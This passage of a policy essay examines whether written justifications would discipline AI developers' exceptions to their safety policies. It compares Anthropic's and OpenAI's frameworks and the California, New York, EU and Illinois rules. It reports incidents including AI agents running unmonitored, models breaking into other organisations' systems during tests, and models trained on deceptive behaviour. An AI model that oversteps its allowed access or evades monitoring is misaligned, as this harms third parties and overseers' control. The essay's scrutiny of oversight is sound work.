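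Eight of the 14 cases are permissive and five are protective, but these counts are weak evidence of how readily developers make exceptions. Calculating an override rate requires the total number of decisions the policies governed, which nobody outside the companies knows. Each new model may require a separate decision for every threshold and safeguard, and officers settle questions of interpretation that never become public. OpenAI could calculate an override rate by counting how often its leadership rejected the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, but those numbers are not public either.

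Developers also choose which exceptions to announce. A pause can reassure customers and regulators, and an unannounced delay to a major release would attract questions anyway. A missed safeguard is embarrassing and easier to keep quiet. Suppose a developer makes 20 permissive and 10 protective exceptions in a year, and announces 2 of the permissive ones and 9 of the protective ones. Protective exceptions would make up 82 percent of those announced but only 33 percent of the total.

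In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic said it would periodically release information about internal reports of possible breaches. Under version 3.1, it must promptly tell the board about a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, but it only "may" tell the public. Its risk reports should still cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described. Anthropic made its four admissions in October 2024 because it looked for breaches and published what it found, so a developer that never checked would appear to have complied better.

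In all the permissive cases, developers broke or rewrote their policies, while in the protective ones they used discretion or a freedom to pause. In none of the 14 cases did a developer lower its safeguards under a clause about rivals. This is partly because the policies set minimum standards, so a developer can do more than a policy requires without changing it, but must break or rewrite it to do less. The two kinds of case also differ in how long they last. OpenAI's training pause lasted two weeks and Anthropic's training delay was planned for at least six weeks, whereas a rewrite applies to every later model until someone changes the text again.

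## Would written reasons discipline AI developers' exceptions?

AI developers already explain some of their safety decisions in writing because their own policies and new laws require it. These documents are much longer than a doctor's note about an antibiotic, but their effect also depends on whether the reasons are written before the decision and whether anyone who reads them can reject them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have to write

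Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since July 2026, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. In each report, it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and why. It must also disclose any noteworthy deviations from the safety practices described in the previous report, including temporary ones, and what they mean for the overall risk. If it started using a powerful new model internally between reports, it must discuss whether that decision still looks reasonable.

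The public might not learn of a deviation, or the developer's explanation for it, until about seven months after it happened. A report can stop covering events 30 days before it appears, and the next report may come six months later.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally get the report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. At least 200 employees also see the full text.

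Outside review is required only if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits too much for an outside researcher to judge its conclusions. People within Anthropic's governance decide whether both conditions hold, although the trust can request a review at any time. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they may publish their disagreements. But they can receive the report up to a week after the board does and then have 30 days to comment, so the executives have already decided by the time they respond. A third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

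OpenAI's closest equivalent is a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under its 2025 framework, staff write one report on what a model can do and another on whether the safeguards are sufficient. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviews both before leadership decides, which is better timing than Anthropic's because people can still change their minds. But the reviewers are colleagues who know the company wants to release the model, and outsiders see only what OpenAI publishes, mainly in system cards.

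### What Anthropic reported in August 2026

Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) and *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describe the failures Anthropic disclosed. The table lists the main ones.

| What went wrong | Extent | Cause that Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons filters did not run on contractors' chats | 11 months, about 133 million exchanges | A setting meant for internal use switched them off |
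| Contractors obtained unauthorised access to models | Several weeks | A flaw that let them get an access key |
| Training rewards depended partly on models' written reasoning | 0.2 to 5.1 percent of training episodes, depending on the model | Leaks that staff found one after another |
| A model learned to imitate bad behaviour | An early stage of one model's training | A bug in the training data |
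| AI agents ran unmonitored near sensitive resources | One task | Old instructions, and an employee outside the monitoring system |
| Models trained on transcripts of deceptive AI behaviour | Several generations of models | Misconfigured filters and poor communication between teams |

The filters are programs that block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people used the affected platforms to rate or talk to models. Outside vendors had recruited them, often without checks that would stop even a fairly unskilled attacker. The same setting switched off the records that normally went to reviewers.

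Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, screen every message people had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62, plus 30 random transcripts from the exercises, and found no clear misuse. This review is reassuring about the flagged transcripts, but it can't show how many harmful chats the model failed to flag.

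All six failures seem to have been accidents rather than deliberate exceptions. Requiring a written reason beforehand can discourage bad decisions, but it wouldn't have prevented a bug such as the one that gave contractors unfiltered access, since nobody appears to have decided that they should have it. The disclosures are more like the angry override comments at the Boston hospital, which helped staff repair faulty alerts. In one case, Anthropic restarted a model's training from a point before the error. It also says it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would check for similar ones.

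Anthropic did make one deliberate, cautious choice when it raised its estimate of the risk that its models would cause catastrophic harm by acting against human intentions from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but recent security incidents had made it less certain. Senior staff disagreed about the change. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the higher rating did not lead to a general slowdown. The written reason shows that the company took its uncertainty seriously, but not that the rating changed any decision.

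### What an outsider can check

A reader of the August report can check whether its arguments are consistent. thezvi did this and found that Anthropic rated the risk "low" in one of its claims, which made it hard to see how the arguments could support "very low". But a reader can't count the transcripts, inspect the filters or find out whether the list of failures is complete. Anthropic took the filter gap as evidence that other unknown gaps were more likely.

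One incident was redacted entirely from the public version. Anthropic asked its model Mythos 5 to compare the draft with internal messages, documents and code. Mythos 5 found the draft largely faithful, but rated the redacted incident among the most informative about how the company's models behave, and argued that Anthropic could have published a less detailed account of it. As the review acknowledged, a review of Claude by Claude is hardly independent, and the trust had not asked for an outside one.

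Outside reviewers saw more of Anthropic's earlier reports than the public did. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, saw all the redacted text in the *Pilot Risk Report* (2025) and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate. METR also reviewed the February 2026 report's section on automated research, with access to five redacted passages, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to indicate which of its conclusions rest on evidence the public can't see, so other readers can tell which ones they could check themselves.

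Outsiders without such access have to rely on the company's answers. After Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified three incidents. Rep. Casar's office then asked which models, period and types of test the review covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there were no other incidents. In a follow-up letter, the office listed these among the questions the company had not fully answered. Without those facts, outsiders cannot tell which number of test runs to use when calculating an incident rate.

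### What the law requires

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require a written reason for an individual exception, but the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million when a developer breaks its own framework. That is less than 0.2 percent of the developer's annual revenue.

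New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, as amended, largely follows California's model. Illinois will require audits from 2028. An auditor who checks whether a developer followed its framework has to look at individual decisions, so audits could cover exceptions for which California and New York don't require reasons.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest in requiring written reasons. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Before releasing a model that could pose large-scale risks, a signatory must explain to the EU's AI Office why those risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. It must also periodically assess whether it has followed its own framework, and record any failures and why they happened.

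| Source of the duty | What the developer must explain | Covers a single exception? | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Noteworthy deviations, and why benefits justify risks | Yes, if noteworthy | Mostly afterwards |
| OpenAI's framework | Why safeguards are sufficient | Only as part of a decision about a model | Before |
| California | Material changes to the framework | No | Within 30 days |
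| New York | Material changes to the framework | No | Afterwards |
| EU code | Why a model's risks are acceptable, and any failure to follow the framework | Yes | Before release, and in later assessments |
| Illinois | Depends on what auditors ask | Probably | Afterwards |

The state laws apply to the framework a developer publishes to comply with them, which may not be its best-known policy. Anthropic handles its SB 53 duties in separate documents, and OpenAI also has a separate compliance document. A developer could therefore rewrite its voluntary policy, or make an exception to it, without being legally required to explain why.

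None of these duties requires developers to track outcomes the way EU banks must track loans after an override. Anthropic's promise to look back at internal deployments comes closest, but the company reviews its own decisions. The EU code has the best combination of timing and reader, since a regulator gets the reasons before or around the time of release. Its main weakness for outsiders is that they may see little of what the regulator reads.

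### Two changes, two kinds of reason

Anthropic's recent rewrites show how much written justifications can vary. Until May 2026, one threshold covered models that could "significantly help" capable groups make weapons more destructive than any past pandemic. The new version covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic judged in the August report that its models may significantly help such groups but do not meet the new threshold. Those models might well have met the old threshold.

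In the policy's change log, Anthropic explains that the new wording is meant "to better track the threat model of concern". That may be true, but it explains as little as a doctor's "aware of interaction". It doesn't show which models would have crossed the old threshold, or whether the company knew that when it changed the threshold. The change may still have had little practical effect. If a model had crossed the old threshold, Anthropic planned to apply its existing type of safeguard to more uses, and thezvi describes the biology filters it imposed anyway as draconian.

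Anthropic gave a better reason for its July change to the threshold for automated AI research. Suppose AI capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year. Progress has since become harder, so they would now improve by only 5 without automated research, but with it they still improve by 10. On a plain reading of the earlier wording, AI has doubled the rate of progress and the model may have crossed the threshold. Under the new wording it has not, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic argues that steady progress gives less reason to expect a runaway acceleration, which the threshold is meant to detect.

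A reader can disagree with that argument, since AI that doubles progress this year might do more next year, and a slowdown elsewhere could hide the danger until late. The threshold also matters because it helps determine when outside review becomes compulsory and when Anthropic must delay development in certain competitive situations. By narrowing it, the company also narrowed the conditions under which others may check its work. The written reason did not prevent this change, but it made the change possible to criticise.

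### Why the findings might not carry over

The antibiotic trial covered thousands of visits to the doctor. AI developers make far fewer decisions of this kind. Suppose one developer makes 20 exceptions and none leads to serious harm. If each exception carried a 5 percent chance of harm, the chance of such a clean record would be

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 percent.

If a developer made 20 exceptions, each with a 14 percent chance of causing harm, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that none of them did. Nobody could tell from 20 harmless exceptions whether the developer had been careful or lucky, so the methods that exposed weak overrides in bail and probation would not work here.

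Harm may also be hard to see. When a model is paused, no one can observe whether releasing it would have caused harm, which is the selective labels problem. A released model's contribution to a weapons plot might stay secret for years. Learning from experience was even harder during the 11-month filter gap because the relevant records never reached reviewers.

No one knows how good the rules are, either. Researchers have tested bail scores against thousands of outcomes, but they have no such test for a capability threshold. If a threshold is too strict, a requirement that discourages exceptions may protect a bad rule and delay useful products or safety research. thezvi wants developers to honour their thresholds but accepts that they must sometimes loosen them, because a rule that nobody can loosen has to start out lenient.

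Perhaps the most important difference is that a developer can rewrite its own policy, whereas a doctor can't rewrite the prescribing guideline. A developer that finds an exception embarrassing to explain can change the policy so that no exception is needed. The bank that forbade overrides had a similar problem when its loan officers altered applicants' details. thezvi expects developers to rewrite a threshold, or otherwise get round it, whenever a model crosses it but seems harmless. If he is right, a duty to explain exceptions could reduce their number without making anyone safer. The duty would have to cover rewrites too, with the same reviewer and standard of evidence.

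### Why they might

A developer's incentives resemble those of a loan officer paid by volume, so its written reasons may be honest and still too favourable. In its August report, Anthropic concluded that the benefits of continuing to develop AI outweigh the risks, citing its safeguards, its research and its support for safety laws. thezvi replies that the company cannot be objective about this. The lending evidence supports him on the direction of the bias but not on its size. The comparison is also imperfect, because a public disaster could hurt a developer far more than one bad loan hurts a loan officer.

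The case for checking records is even stronger. The reviewers who checked patients' charts for the monitoring that doctors had promised didn't need to know whether the patients came to harm. An AI auditor could likewise list the safeguards that a developer says are running and test whether they are. Such a test on Anthropic's contractor platforms could have exposed the missing filters at any time in those 11 months. The company's small number of big decisions would not matter, because a safeguard operates on millions of conversations.

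But an auditor who only read the reasons would have missed that gap. Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk when it wrote its February report, so the report contained no claim about them to check. To find such gaps, auditors would need access to the systems themselves and freedom to look where the developer had not. The annual procedural check in Anthropic's policy might confirm that a report appeared on time and that the right people approved it, but still miss filters that were switched off.

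The size of the effects in other professions is therefore a poor guide to AI. No one can convert the fall in antibiotic prescribing into a number of AI releases avoided. The ways written reasons fail are more likely to carry over, because they depend on how people and organisations ordinarily behave. People who write reasons keep fewer promises than they make, and reviewers inside an organisation tend to accept reasons that suit it.

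Developers' explanations of incidents need the same caution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes two incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the company's models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm while pursuing a narrow task. The explanation is specific enough to suggest remedies, but until an independent review is complete, it remains the company's diagnosis of its own incidents. Anthropic planned such a review with METR.

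### Reporting in place of a pledge

These questions are central to the dispute over version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which dropped a general promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate and adopted plans, public goals and risk reports instead. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic credits the old policy with real achievements. The company got its stronger safeguards running in May 2025, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. But Anthropic came to see fixed lists of future controls as too rigid, and now prefers to specify what a developer must be able to argue about the risk. On this view, a company that explains its decisions in detail can respond to new evidence and still answer for what it does.

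*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Someone might have joined the company, for example, because it had promised to stop if it could not make a model safe. A later explanation, however candid, can't let that person make the choice again. thezvi also argues that a commitment to a threshold is most useful when the company has come to think that it should not apply, because that is when the pressure to release a model is most likely to distort the company's judgment.

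The August report partly supports both sides. thezvi, who had been sceptical of risk reports, says he was wrong, because Anthropic revealed embarrassing failures it could have kept quiet. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made mostly good decisions about what to release. But Anthropic could have disclosed its failures without dropping its pledge. It had published its own breaches in 2024, when the pledge was still in force.

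A pledge is also less valuable if everyone expects the company to rewrite it once it becomes burdensome, and this one was always conditional. The critics have the better argument about predictability, but Anthropic can reasonably argue that honesty requires a company to stop making a promise it doesn't expect to keep.

Dated public goals can restore some of the predictability. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) records that the company finished an internal report on data retention on 29 March and would publish a new goal, or announce that it would not, within six weeks. An update on the subject followed on 5 May, before the deadline, and outsiders can check the dates. However, Anthropic chooses roadmap goals that it considers achievable, while people who relied on the old pledge wanted to know what the company would do if the necessary safeguards proved unachievable.
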